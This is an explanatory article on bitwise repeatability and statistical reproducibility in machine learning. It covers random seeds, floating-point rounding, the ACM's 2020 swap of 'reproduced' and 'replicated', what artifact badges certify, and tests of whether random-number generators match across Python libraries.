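# Repeatability and reproducibility in computational science, and what they mean for machine-learning results

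## What it means to run a program twice

Computational science is research that gets its results by running programs. It includes physics simulations, statistical analysis of large data sets, and machine learning, in which a program adjusts a mathematical model to fit a set of examples. In principle, anyone who has the program and the data can rerun the whole study and compare the results.

The second run often differs from the first, and researchers disagree about how much that matters, partly because they disagree about what a second run is for. *Bitwise repeatability* means that every run of a program under specified, fixed conditions gives output identical in every bit. *Statistical reproducibility* means that a conclusion holds again when researchers repeat the experiment with fresh runs, whether or not anybody can recreate any of the original runs. An experiment can have either property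 without the other. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, uses its own terms, which depend on who does the rerunning and whose code they use.

### A training run

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a *training run* sets them. *Linear Regression Implementation from Scratch*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a very small example. The program generates 2,000 data points from a known rule with two weights (2 and −3.4) and a constant (4.2), adds a little noise, and sets aside 1,000 points to check the model later. Training tries to recover the three numbers from the other 1,000.

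It does so by repeated correction. The program picks starting values for the weights, takes a small batch of examples, and measures how far off the model's predictions are. For each weight it works out the gradient, meaning how the error would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that shrinks the error. Then it takes the next batch. In symbols,

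$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i \in B_t} g_i(w_t)$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates, $B_t$ for the current batch of $b$ examples, $g_i$ for the gradient of the error on example $i$, and $\eta$ for the step size. When the updates stop, the program scores the finished model on test data that played no part in training. That score, say the percentage of images the model labels correctly, is usually the number that ends up in the paper.

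Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a difference between two runs affects every later update. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives 450,000 as the number of updates for training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, with 90 passes through 1.28 million images in batches of 256. A difference that appears early in such a run can grow or fade over hundreds of thousands of updates.

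### Where random numbers come in

Before training starts, researchers divide the examples into a training set and a test set, usually at random. This *data split* can change a model's score. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, cite work on parsers, programs that work out the grammar of sentences, in which scores varied by 2 to 12 percent between the standard split and random ones. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that resampling the data generally caused more than twice as much variance as redrawing the starting weights.

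Those starting weights are random too. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Units that started with equal weights would generally receive equal updates and keep computing the same thing, so the program draws the initial values at random (*weight initialisation*). It also *shuffles* the training examples, often before each pass, which changes what each batch contains. Many networks also use *dropout*, in which the program switches off a random selection of units at every update. This makes the model less likely to fit the quirks of its training examples.

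Experimenters can fix some of these random draws and vary another. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in initialisation, only in data order, or only in dropout. Networks with nearly the same accuracy still made different predictions on individual inputs, and changing the initialisation often produced more of these differences than changing the data order or the dropout.

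Different sources of randomness do not seem to add separate shares of variation to a result, so fixing one and leaving the rest free gives less stability than the size of that source suggests. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes language models with 300 million weights in which only initialisation and data order were random. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0076 when only initialisation varied, 0.0072 when only data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. Two independent sources of that size would have combined to about 0.0105. Five runs per setting give only rough estimates, but Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, saw the same pattern in image generators, whose training also draws fresh noise at every update. Independent sources would have combined to a spread of 0.50 there, but the actual spread was 0.44.

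### Seeds and states

A program gets its random draws from a *pseudorandom number generator*, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. A toy version takes a number from 0 to 15, multiplies it by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, through all sixteen values, before it comes back to 7. Anyone who starts from 7 gets the same sequence.

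The number that the rule carries from one step to the next is the generator's *state*, and it determines every later output. The toy's state is small enough for a user to choose directly, but generators for real work have far larger ones. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Mersenne Twister, Python's default, has a state of 624 32-bit integers plus an index, or about 2.4 kilobytes. The user therefore supplies only a *seed*, a short number such as 42, and the software library expands it into a full state.

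*Parallel Random Number Generation*, part of the documentation for NumPy, Python's main numerical library, describes a naive way of expanding a seed, which is to put it into the last of the 624 slots and fill the rest with zeros. The resulting state is valid but poor, and neighbouring seeds such as 12345 and 12346 then produce very similar streams. NumPy instead scrambles the seed so that close seeds lead to distant states. Even with scrambling, a short seed can't reach every state, because a 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, while the Mersenne Twister's state is nearly 20,000 bits long. NumPy's *Bit generators* advises against seeds shorter than 32 bits for general use.

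Someone repeating a run can use a seed to return the generator to the start of its stream, provided the same expansion rule turns the seed into a state. A saved state can return the generator to any point in the stream, including one partway through a training run that crashed after three days.

A short program in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (Benureau and Rougier, 2017) shows what setting a random seed does and does not achieve. The program takes ten steps, each +1 or −1 at random, and records its position after each. Without a seed, every run gives a different walk. Adding one line that sets the seed to 1 makes every run give the same walk. With the seed set to 439, in the Python versions Benureau and Rougier used, all ten steps are +1 on every run, although a fair walk does this on average once in 1,024 tries. That result is perfectly repeatable but a misleading guide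 to how random walks behave. Benureau and Rougier therefore advise checking that a conclusion holds across many different seeds.

A seed also controls only the random-number generators it is set for. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images together with text, reports that its seed controlled weight initialisation and dropout but not data shuffling. Three runs with different seeds therefore went through the examples in the same order, so the spread among their results left out the variation that data order ordinarily adds.

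### How a computer adds

Suppose two runs share every random draw. They can still come apart, because computer arithmetic rounds.

Computers store most non-whole numbers in *floating-point* form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates the consequences with an imaginary machine that keeps three decimal digits. It can store 1230 and 23.4, but their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the machine stores 1250. Real machines work in binary and usually keep more digits. Python's standard floating-point numbers have 53 significant bits, or roughly 16 decimal digits. Even so, every operation can introduce a new rounding error, as Python's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* notes.

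The errors are tiny, but they depend on the order of the operations. Take 0.1 and the number 1e20, which is a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1

The two lines are mathematically equal, but the machine gives different results. The numbers it can represent near 1e20 are 16,384 apart, so in the first line adding 0.1 to 1e20 rounds back to 1e20, and the subtraction then gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added, so the result is 0.1.

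That example is extreme, and a milder one gives a better idea of scale. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that sum to zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.0000000001, with their negatives) and added them in 10,000 random orders. The computer produced 102 different totals, all within about 0.0000000000000001 of zero. An error that small would not matter in a finished result, but training consists largely of sums. The update formula above contains one, and so does the work of nearly every unit in the network. Warden, in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*, estimates that a training run may need trillions of operations, enough to make it almost certain that a change in the order of addition will show up somewhere. The order can change between two runs of the same code because of how parallel hardware divides up the work.

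### Three levels of agreement

To see when two runs agree, suppose a team has a script that trains two image classifiers, one by method A and one by method B, and tests each on the same 1,000 images. The team runs the script twice and gets the following results, which are invented for this example.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One of A's weights, as stored | 0.48210937 | 0.48210943 |
| A: correct out of 1,000 | 914 | 912 |
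| A: accuracy as reported | 91% | 91% |
| B: correct out of 1,000 | 899 | 893 |
| B: accuracy as reported | 90% | 89% |
| Claim | A beats B | A beats B |

The runs differ in their *bits*, since a difference in the seventh decimal place of a single weight is enough. Their *reported numbers* match for A but not for B. Both runs support the same *claim*.

Agreement on the reported number depends partly on how the team rounds. With one decimal place, A's accuracy would be 91.4% in one run and 91.2% in the other, so that match would disappear too. Even if A had got 914 images right both times, its two versions might have failed on different images, which is the kind of disagreement Apicella and colleagues measured. Gundersen and colleagues use a separate category, "outcome reproducibility", which requires the same label on every test image and so falls between identical bits and an identical score.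 Other researchers can seldom check it, because only 4 percent of AI studies shared their outcomes, according to a 2018 count that Gundersen and colleagues cite.

Real training runs diverge in the same way. Dufour and colleagues trained one image generator 24 times with the same initial weights, data order and training noise, so that only rounding differences from the parallel hardware remained. The finished networks typically differed by 5 to 6 percent of the overall size of their weights, and one differed by 33 percent. Yet they scored nearly the same on FID, a standard measure of image quality, with a standard deviation of 0.047. When the random draws varied as well, the standard deviation was 0.438, around an average score of 34.7.

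If two runs produce the same bits throughout, the same analysis of them must yield the same numbers and the same claim. But the second run is then a copy of the first, so it would reproduce even a fluke, as seed 439 does. Runs can also support the same claim without producing the same bits. "A beats B" can hold in a hundred runs of which no two match bit for bit. It can also fail after a small change. For example, if B had got 913 images right in the second run, the paper would have reported 91% for both A and B, although B would have been one image ahead.

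In *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN repeatability study* (2025), Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo, David Hill and colleagues at Université Clermont Auvergne argue that scientific code must produce bit-for-bit identical results each time it runs under the same conditions, because otherwise nobody can debug it properly. They grant that reproducing a conclusion requires only similar results, but argue that it also depends on a sound, repeatable program.

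## The ACM definitions and what the badges certify

David Hill's group takes its vocabulary from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability*, Antunes and Hill (2024) call the ACM's current definitions the standard that authors should follow. The three terms differ in who does the second study (the same team or a different one) and with what setup. The setup is the measurement procedure, the measuring system and the operating conditions. In a computational study, that largely means the *artifacts*, which are the code, data and scripts that the authors made for it.

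| Team | Setup | Term before the 2020 swap | Term since | The ACM's wording for computational experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Repeatability | Repeatability | "a researcher can reliably repeat her own computation" |
| Different | Same | Replicability | Reproducibility | a group gets the same result "using the author's own artifacts" |
| Different | Different | Reproducibility | Replicability | a group gets the same result with artifacts "which they develop completely independently" |

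If the team that trained classifiers A and B reruns its own script and gets the same result, the result is repeatable. If another laboratory downloads and runs the script and gets the same result, the result is reproducible in the current sense. If that laboratory instead writes its own program from the description in the paper and gets the same result, the result is replicable. The ACM has no word for the same team using a different setup, as when a group rewrites its own simulation in another language to check it.

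All three definitions ask for the same result "with stated precision", so researchers have to decide how close is close enough. (Antunes and Hill think that for repeatability on an ordinary computer the answer should be zero difference.)

### The 2020 swap

The ACM's first definitions, adopted in 2016, conflicted with usage in most other fields. The US National Academies pointed this out in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019): in computational science, "reproducibility" already meant rerunning the author's code, and in economics, clinical research and the social sciences, a replication collects new data.

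The push to change came through the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), which sets standards for publishers and libraries. infoDOCKET's *Standards* (2019) reports that a NISO project to find compatible definitions and badges for reproducible computing research was approved that January. By December, a working group of 17 had draft badges ready, which the slides in STM's *Reproducibility in Practice* (2019) present alongside the National Academies' definitions. NISO advised the ACM to bring its terms into line with the wider scientific community. The ACM's Publications Board then voted to swap "reproduced" and "replicated" and changed nothing else, according to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

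Badges issued until 14 May 2020 count as version 1.0, and later ones as version 1.1, though sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, a guide for computer-systems authors, dates the change to July. The ACM made the change before NISO had finished its own definitions. NISO (2020) collected comments on its draft until 18 June and approved the final version, *Reproducibility Badging and Definitions* (2021), the following January.

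A "Results Replicated" badge from 2018 therefore certifies what a "Results Reproduced" badge certifies today. The ACM did not alter the original documents, but it put version numbers on new badges and promised to add the badge history to each paper's page in its digital library.

The text of a paper has no version number to show which ACM definitions it uses, and its date is not much help either. Antunes and Hill looked at a small sample of mostly well-known papers and found eight that used the old ACM sense, published between 2009 and 2019, and four that used the new one. Konrad Hinsen and Victoria Stodden, two prominent authors in the field, switched definitions years before the ACM did, Hinsen between 2014 and 2017 and Stodden between 2011 and 2014. The only safe way to tell which sense a paper from those years uses is to check whose code and data the second team used.

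### Borrowed from the science of measurement

The phrase "stated precision" sounds odd applied to software because the ACM adapted its definitions from metrology, the science of measurement. The standard reference in that field is the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2006) from the JCGM, a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. In metrology, repeatability and reproducibility both describe precision, meaning how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Repeatability is the precision a laboratory gets when it repeats a measurement within a short time using the same procedure, operators, instruments, conditions and location. Reproducibility is the precision across different locations, operators and measuring systems.

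Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, quotes a chemistry textbook by Miller and Miller that makes this concrete. A student who measures the concentration of a solution five times in quick succession, with the same glassware, learns about repeatability. If five people in five laboratories each do it once, the spread of their results reflects reproducibility. The textbook relates the two by

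$$s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2$$

Here $s_r$ is the repeatability standard deviation, the typical spread of results within one laboratory. $s_L^2$ is the variance due to differences between laboratories, such as a poorly calibrated instrument in one of them. $s_R$ is the reproducibility standard deviation, the spread to expect among single results from different laboratories. The variances add because the formula treats each laboratory's offset as independent of the random error in each measurement.

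The formula carries over to machine learning fairly well. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that repeated training runs in one laboratory vary by 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, and that laboratories differ from one another by a further 0.4. Then $s_R$ is 0.5, since 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If every laboratory then fixes its own random seed and gets identical runs each time, $s_r$ falls to zero. But if the seeds caused the variation within each laboratory, they now cause the same variation between laboratories, because each has its own seed. The differences between laboratories grow to 0.5, so $s_R$ does not change and the laboratories' results are no closer together than before.

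In metrology, reproducibility is a quantity that a laboratory reports. The ACM turned it into a property that a result either has or lacks. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, says that "some leap occurred" between the metrology vocabulary and the ACM's definitions. She notes that the vocabulary does not define "replicability", and that its "reproducibility" could just as well describe rerunning the author's code, since the researcher and the computer change while the object of study stays the same.

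The 2020 swap brought the ACM's terms into line with other sciences but moved them away from the metrologists' definitions, on which they were based. Before the swap, "reproducibility" required a different team, a different measuring system and a different location, which is nearly the metrologists' list. It now means a different team with the *same* measuring system.

Plesser's account of these origins contains a misquotation. He quotes section 2.23 of the vocabulary as its "reproducibility condition", in which the procedure and the location stay the same over an extended period while other conditions may change. In the 2006 draft that he cites, section 2.23 defines the *intermediate precision condition*, and the passage matches that entry word for word. The real reproducibility condition comes two entries later and requires different locations, operators and measuring systems. The edition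 that JCGM eventually published has the same list. The misquotation also contradicts the textbook example that Plesser quotes just before it. The ACM's definitions do not contain the error.

Intermediate precision would be a useful idea for computing. It covers a laboratory that measures again months later with a new instrument or new staff. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), metrologists' main standard on measurement accuracy, added it to the repeatability and reproducibility conditions in the 1986 edition. The computing equivalent is a team that reruns its own code a year later on a new machine with updated libraries. Under the ACM's definitions, this is no longer quite the same setup, but the team is the same, so none of the three terms really fits.

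### Rival usages

In 2020 the ACM adopted a convention that goes back to Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who processed recordings of seismic waves. From at least 1990 he required his students to prepare their theses so that a colleague could rebuild the calculations and figures with a single command. He used "reproduce" to mean running the same software on the same data and getting the same results. Claerbout and Martin Karrenbach wrote in 1992 that judging this no longer needed an expert because "a clerk can do it". In 2006 the biostatistician Roger Peng and colleagues distinguished reproducibility from *replication*, which they described as confirmation by independent investigators with independent data, methods and laboratories. They proposed reproducibility as the attainable minimum for studies that are too expensive to repeat or that depend on a one-off event such as an outbreak.

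In a 2009 paper for a machine-learning workshop, Chris Drummond used the words the other way round, writing that reproducibility requires changes and replicability avoids them. He drew this distinction while arguing that rerunning an author's code has little scientific value. Barba identifies the paper as apparently the first to swap the terms directly, and considers the swap arbitrary because Drummond's only stated reason was "I think it reasonable". Plesser disagrees with Drummond about the value of keeping code but defends his terminology because it brought computing closer to the experimental sciences. The metrology vocabulary gives Plesser some support, since it ties "reproducibility" to changed conditions. But it does not cover "replicability", and by 2009 the opposite usage was well established in computational research.

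Barba's survey of the literature sorts usage into three groups. Group A (12 works) makes no distinction between the words, B1 (20 works) follows Claerbout and Peng, and B2 (11 works) follows Drummond and the ACM's definitions at the time. By discipline, B2 contains only computer science, represented by the ACM, and microbiology and immunology. B1 includes signal processing, epidemiology, statistics and much of biomedicine, while political scientists and economists mostly make no distinction. Barba chose these works to illustrate the disagreement, so the counts don't show how common each usage is, but they help explain why NISO asked the ACM, rather than everyone else, to change its usage.

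Steven Goodman and colleagues tried to get round the problem in 2016 by keeping one noun and adding adjectives:

- *Methods reproducibility* means giving enough detail about procedures and data for others to repeat the same procedures exactly.
- *Results reproducibility* means getting the same results from an independent study whose procedures match the original as closely as possible.
- *Inferential reproducibility* means drawing the same conclusions, whether from an independent replication or from a reanalysis of the original study.

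Plesser hoped that Goodman's terms would end the dispute over terminology, but researchers disagree about how they correspond to the ACM's. Plesser equates results reproducibility with independent work on new artifacts, which the ACM now calls replicability. Antunes and Hill equate it with the ACM's current "reproducibility", though they add that the ACM's version uses exactly the same materials. Plesser's reading seems better, because Goodman's definition requires an independent study, and rerunning the original script is not an independent study even if another team does it.

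The newest scheme conflicts with the ACM's on "repeatability", the ACM's one stable term. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) uses the word as an umbrella for three kinds of check: the same data with the same analysis (reproducibility), the same data with a justifiable alternative analysis (robustness), and independent data (replicability). Under that scheme, a study can be "repeatable" because a different team confirmed it with new data, whereas the ACM uses the term for a team repeating its own experiment with the same setup.

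### New artifacts or new data

The ACM's post-2020 definitions use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in broadly the same way as the National Academies' definitions, but they cover different studies. Antunes and Hill state that the two sets of definitions are equivalent. For the National Academies, reproducibility means consistent results from the same input data, computational steps, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means consistent results across studies of the same question, "each of which has obtained its own data". The ACM's definition of replicability requires a different team and independently developed artifacts, but does not mention new data.

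A dataset can itself be an artifact, which might seem to close the gap. But the conference group ETAPS, following the ACM's policy, limits the word to digital objects that the authors created for the study or generated by doing it. A public collection of images that thousands of researchers share is not one of those. The two sets of definitions therefore come apart in several quite ordinary cases:

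| Follow-up study | ACM since 2020 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| Another team runs the authors' code on the authors' data | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| Another team writes new code and uses the same public dataset | Replicability | Neither: the code is new, the data are not |
| Another team runs the authors' code on newly collected data | Reproducibility at most, because it relies on the authors' code | Replicability |
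| The original team collects new data and repeats the study | No term | Replicability |
| Another team writes new code and collects new data | Replicability | Replicability |

The fourth row follows from an explicit choice about who can replicate a study. The National Academies allow investigators to replicate their own work in the same laboratory, whereas the ACM reserves the word for a different team.

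The second row matters most for machine learning because so many papers train and test on shared datasets. A team that reimplements a method and gets the same accuracy on the same test images has shown that the result did not depend on a quirk of the original code, but has not tested whether the method works on other images. The ACM calls this a replication and the National Academies do not, so a claim that a machine-learning result "replicated" may or may not mean that the method was tested on new data.

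NISO's working group had found a compromise of sorts. Its draft badge for replicated findings, in the STM slides, required an independent study of the same question, "potentially using new artifacts or methods". That wording suggests new artifacts but does not require them. The ACM described its vote as adopting the NISO standard, but it adopted only the order of the two words and kept its own definitions.

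### What machine-learning papers mean by "reproducible"

Even if everyone agreed on what the three terms mean, the definitions would leave out much of what machine-learning researchers discuss as reproducibility. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 that were presented as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and sorted each by its main concern.

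| Main concern | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Model selection: how to tell reliably which of several models is better | 19.8% |
| Reproducibility: a different team, the authors' code and data | 16.8% |
| Replicability: a different team, different code and/or data | 15.8% |
| Incentives for rigorous work | 13.9% |
| Repeatability: the original authors, their own code and data | 12.9% |
| Maintainability: keeping a system running as people, code and data change | 12.9% |
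| Adaptability: the original code on new data | 4.0% |
| Quality of labels and data | 4.0% |

The ACM's three concepts account for 46 of the 101 papers. The largest group is about whether "A beats B" is a sound conclusion, which identical reruns cannot determine. Raff and colleagues also had to broaden the ACM's definition to fit the literature. Their "replicability" covers new code, new data or both, which merges the cases that the ACM and the National Academies separate.

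They also divide repeatability by time. They call getting the same result next year, after the software has changed, maintainability. "Instantaneous" repeatability is the ability to get the same result again while the code is still under development, and they found surprisingly little research on it. This is the kind that matters for Hill's argument, because programmers do most of their debugging during development.

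### What a badge certifies

The ACM's definitions exist to support a system of badges, which are marks that a journal or conference attaches to a paper. *SIGIR Initiative to Implement ACM Artifact Review and Badging* (Ferro and Kelly, 2018) sets out the original policy, which has three categories.

*Artifacts Available* means that the authors have placed their artifacts in a public archive with a permanent identifier. A personal web page doesn't qualify. The badge doesn't require anyone to have checked that the code works.

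The *Artifacts Evaluated* badge means independent reviewers have audited the artifacts, which can stay private. For the lower level, *Functional*, the reviewers must find the artifacts documented, consistent, complete and runnable. The higher level, *Reusable*, is for artifacts documented and structured well enough that others can build on them.

*Results Validated* means that a person or team other than the authors has obtained the paper's main results. It has two forms, whose names were swapped in 2020. "Results Reproduced" now means that the others used the authors' artifacts at least in part. "Results Replicated" now means that they worked "without the use of author-supplied artifacts", in the wording that the software-engineering conference FSE gives its reviewers.

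None of these badges certifies repeatability, the first term ACM defines. The results badges require someone other than the author to obtain the results, while repeatability concerns whether authors can get the same result again with their own code. Evaluators could easily run a program twice and compare the output files, but the policy does not require it. A paper can therefore receive every badge without anyone, including its authors, having established that the program gives the same output twice.

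The results badge is also looser than the definition behind it. The definition requires the same result to a stated precision. For the badge, exact agreement is "not required, or even expected", and the bits and reported numbers may differ as long as the paper's main claims don't change. In the invented example of classifiers A and B, a paper that reported the first run would still earn its badge if an evaluator obtained the second, because A beats B in both.

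How strictly reviewers test a result before awarding a badge varies, because the ACM leaves the procedure to its special interest groups. Under the systems guide on sysartifacts, reviewers work "within the allowed tolerance" and award the badge if their results are consistent with the main claims. The supercomputing conference SC25 allows reviewers eight hours per paper, not counting time spent waiting for shared machines. That is enough time to rerun many experiments once, but far too little to repeat a large training run, let alone with twenty different seeds. If the submitted script fixes the seed, a single rerun on similar hardware may do little more than duplicate the original run.

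### Badges for AI systems in 2026

The ACM Conference on AI and Agentic Systems (CAIS), held in San Jose in May 2026, is an example of this process in current AI research. The conference covers work that includes "agents", programs in which a model carries out tasks in many steps. Artifact evaluation was optional. ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation* gives 24 April as the deadline for artifacts and 11 May for decisions, which left evaluators 17 days to review one or two artifacts each.

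Authors could apply for three combinations of badges. ACM CAIS's *Badges* recommends Available, Functional and Reproduced together for the vast majority of software. The combination of Available and Functional is for datasets and for systems that need a special environment the authors cannot share. Functional and Reproduced is for software or hardware that has to stay private. The conference offered no badge for replication by independent means, which is understandable because 17 days is too short to redevelop an AI system from scratch.

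Under ACM CAIS's *Call for Artifacts*, evaluators first check that they can open the artifact and run a minimal example, a stage called "kick-the-tires". They then try to rerun the paper's experiments and can ask the authors questions anonymously. The organisers preferred artifacts that run on an ordinary laptop or desktop, and asked authors who needed special hardware to arrange access in advance. Authors could include proprietary models and data without releasing them. A paper can therefore earn a "Reproduced" badge at CAIS even if its readers have no access to the system the evaluators ran.

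For the Functional badge, the checklists require authors to describe their exact environment, including the operating system and hardware, and to list their software dependencies precisely. For the Reproduced badge, authors must supply a single script for each experiment, documented well enough for a researcher to see that it corresponds to the paper's claims, because "merely producing the right output is not enough". An evaluator's active work should take no more than a few minutes unless something goes wrong.

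The checklists do not cover random seeds, the number of runs, or how far a rerun's results may differ from the published figures. If an agent completed 63 of 100 tasks in the paper but 58 in the evaluator's rerun, the evaluator has to judge from the paper's claims whether the result has been reproduced.

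## Bitwise repeatability, and why a seed does not guarantee it

Two outputs are bitwise identical if every bit matches, so comparing them requires no judgement. It is harder to specify the conditions under which they should match. A program can give identical output twice on one laptop but different output on another laptop, or on the same laptop after an update.

### A definition

Everything that can affect the output $y$ of a run falls into one of five groups:

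$$y = F(c, d, e, s, u)$$

Here $c$ is the code, $d$ the data, $e$ the environment (hardware, operating system and libraries), and $s$ the starting state of every random-number generator in the program. The last term, $u$, is everything that nobody controls, such as which of two parallel threads finishes first. (A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program.) The program is bitwise repeatable under the conditions $c, d, e, s$ if

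$$F(c, d, e, s, u) = F(c, d, e, s, u')$$

for every $u$ and $u'$ that can occur. In other words, the uncontrolled part makes no difference to the output.

At best, a seed fixes $s$. Often it fixes only part of $s$, because a program can contain several generators. In the lecture slides *Parallélisme et reproductibilité de modèles stochastiques*, Hill (2025) reports finding three in one machine-learning program for a medical application. A generator's state can also include more than people expect. One function in Python's random module generates bell-curve numbers in pairs, returns one and keeps the other for the next call. Python's saved state therefore includes this leftover number as well as the Mersenne Twister's 624 words and index. Someone who copied only the words and index could get a different series of bell-curve numbers.

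A seed does not control $u$. A comment in the same Python code warns that two threads calling the bell-curve function at the same moment may both receive the same number. Whether they do depends on timing, so it can differ between runs with the same seed.

The uncontrolled part need not involve random numbers. Hill describes a simulation of electrons whose output files differed between two runs under the same conditions. The cause was FFTW, a library for Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into frequencies. In some modes, FFTW times several algorithms on the machine and picks one based on the results. Small differences in timing can change which algorithm it picks, and so change the rounding.

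The definition covers every $u$ that can occur, so a few matching runs can't prove that a program meets it. If one run in a hundred differs from the usual output, twenty reruns will all match about 82 percent of the time. A single mismatch shows that the program does not meet the definition.

### From the same machine to years later

The claim gets stronger as the experimenter holds fewer conditions fixed. Each row of the table allows one more condition to change, so a program that satisfies one row also satisfies all the rows above it.

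| What may differ between runs | How a program can fail |
|---|---|
| Only the uncontrolled part | Threads finish in a different order, and a sum rounds differently |
| Also the other inputs in the batch | A server processes one user's question together with different questions from other users, and the order of additions changes |
| Also the hardware | Another processor rounds or adds differently |
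| Also the library | Another library turns the same generator state into different numbers |
| Also the date | An update replaces the algorithm behind a function |

The second row is known as *batch invariance*.

NumPy guarantees little more than the first row for its current random-number interface. Its *Compatibility policy* promises the same stream of numbers for the same seed and the same sequence of calls, on the same build of NumPy, in the same environment and on the same machine. The policy calls these conditions "very strict" and cites differences between processors as one reason for not promising more.

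Python's developers make a stronger promise that covers less of the library. Hettinger (2015) explains in *random.randrange() biased output* that random(), which draws a number between 0 and 1, has to give the same sequence in every minor release of Python 3. The sequences from other functions may change in a minor release, but not in a bug-fix release.

Kern (2018) recounts in *NEP 19 — Random number generator policy* that for a decade every version of NumPy had to produce exactly the same random numbers, a rule that applied to no other numerical part of the library. He proposed letting new code change and freezing the old interface for people who needed its numbers. As a result, the two interfaces now use different methods to draw numbers from a bell curve, and NumPy's *What's New or Different* warns that the new one can't reproduce the old one's values exactly. This affects machine learning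 because programs often draw a network's starting weights from a bell curve.

### How much difference to allow

Antunes and Hill want the ACM's "stated precision" to mean zero difference on classical computers, which are designed to be deterministic. The same program on the same machine should give the same bits, and they think debugging requires this.

Deterministic hardware does not guarantee bitwise repeatability, as the image generators of Dufour and colleagues showed. Antunes and Hill set it as a standard for software to meet, though they know that parallel programs often give different results from run to run.

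They make an exception for quantum computers, where results are probabilistic and a stated precision makes sense. They describe a test in which Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, had to find one marked value out of eight using three qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. A simulation predicted a 94 percent success rate, but real machines reached 60 percent at most. Runs of the same code on the same machine also gave statistically different results, so these machines would have failed even a fairly tolerant standard. In his 2025 slides, Hill gives a success rate of 3.6 percent for a five-qubit version on Kyoto, a 127-qubit machine. Random guessing among 32 values would be right 3.1 percent of the time.

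For classical computers, the main objection to zero tolerance is that it makes results hard to move from one machine to another. If a result counted only when every bit matched on the new machine, most results would be tied to the kind of machine that first produced them. Hill compared an ordinary Intel-type processor with a Xeon Phi, an accelerator with a different design. With the best compiler settings, the two agreed bit for bit in single precision (about seven decimal digits) but not in double precision (about sixteen). His colleagues did get identical bits from versions of the electron simulation for an ordinary processor and for a GPU, a chip that does thousands of calculations in parallel, but they had to turn off optimisations, force both chips to add in the same order, and write their own versions of basic functions such as sine and square root. The repeatable GPU version was 20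 times slower.

That would also throw away useful evidence. When two different machines agree closely, the result probably isn't due to a peculiarity of either one. Antunes and Hill grant this and add that changing the hardware can help in this way only if the comparison allows a tolerance. The two positions are compatible, because the standard can be zero difference when the conditions stay the same and a stated tolerance when the machine changes.

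Someone still has to choose the tolerance. Hill prints three numbers from each of the two electron runs that disagreed. The first pair differs by about one part in eight million and the third by about one part in 14,000. All three pairs would pass with a tolerance of one part in 10,000, but the third would fail with one part in 100,000. Hill adds that the equations are nonlinear and may behave chaotically in places, so a difference harmless in one run might grow in another.

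### Two generators in four libraries

Generating random integers involves no rounding, so different machines and libraries should not produce even slightly different results. Near agreement between two streams also means little, because if a library skips one number, every later number is in the wrong place. In their 2026 experiment, Bertrand and colleagues therefore count a generator as portable only if it gives the same output as the original implementation. For programs in general, they ask for the same output "within a stated precision".

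The experiment tested whether the same generator gives the same numbers in different libraries when each loads the same full state. A shared seed doesn't ensure matching numbers, because libraries expand seeds into starting states differently.

The team chose two generators, the Mersenne Twister and Philox. The Mersenne Twister stores a list of words, each a whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295 ($2^{32} - 1$). It scrambles them one after another to make its output, and computes a new list when it has used them all. Philox combines a counter with a key instead of storing a list. It uses techniques from cryptography to do this, and each value of the counter yields four words. A program can jump to any point in the stream by setting the counter, so thousands of threads can share the work, which suits GPUs.

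The four libraries were Python's random module, NumPy, and two libraries widely used for neural networks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. The team tested NumPy's old and new interfaces separately. PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors and Philox on GPUs. The team took the reference stream for the Mersenne Twister from the inventors' C program, seeded with 42. For Philox, they used a test file that accompanies the original code and lists the correct output for three starting states. The original Philox has no seeding function, so the team could test Philox only by loading states.

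| Generator and library | Same seed | Same state | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mersenne Twister: Python, fractions | No | Yes | Yes, from a state |
| Mersenne Twister: Python, integers | No | No | Yes, from a state |
| Mersenne Twister: NumPy, old interface | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mersenne Twister: NumPy, new interface | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mersenne Twister: PyTorch, integers | No | No | Yes |
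| Mersenne Twister: PyTorch, fractions | No | No | No |
| Philox: NumPy | – | No | Yes |
| Philox: TensorFlow | – | No | Yes |
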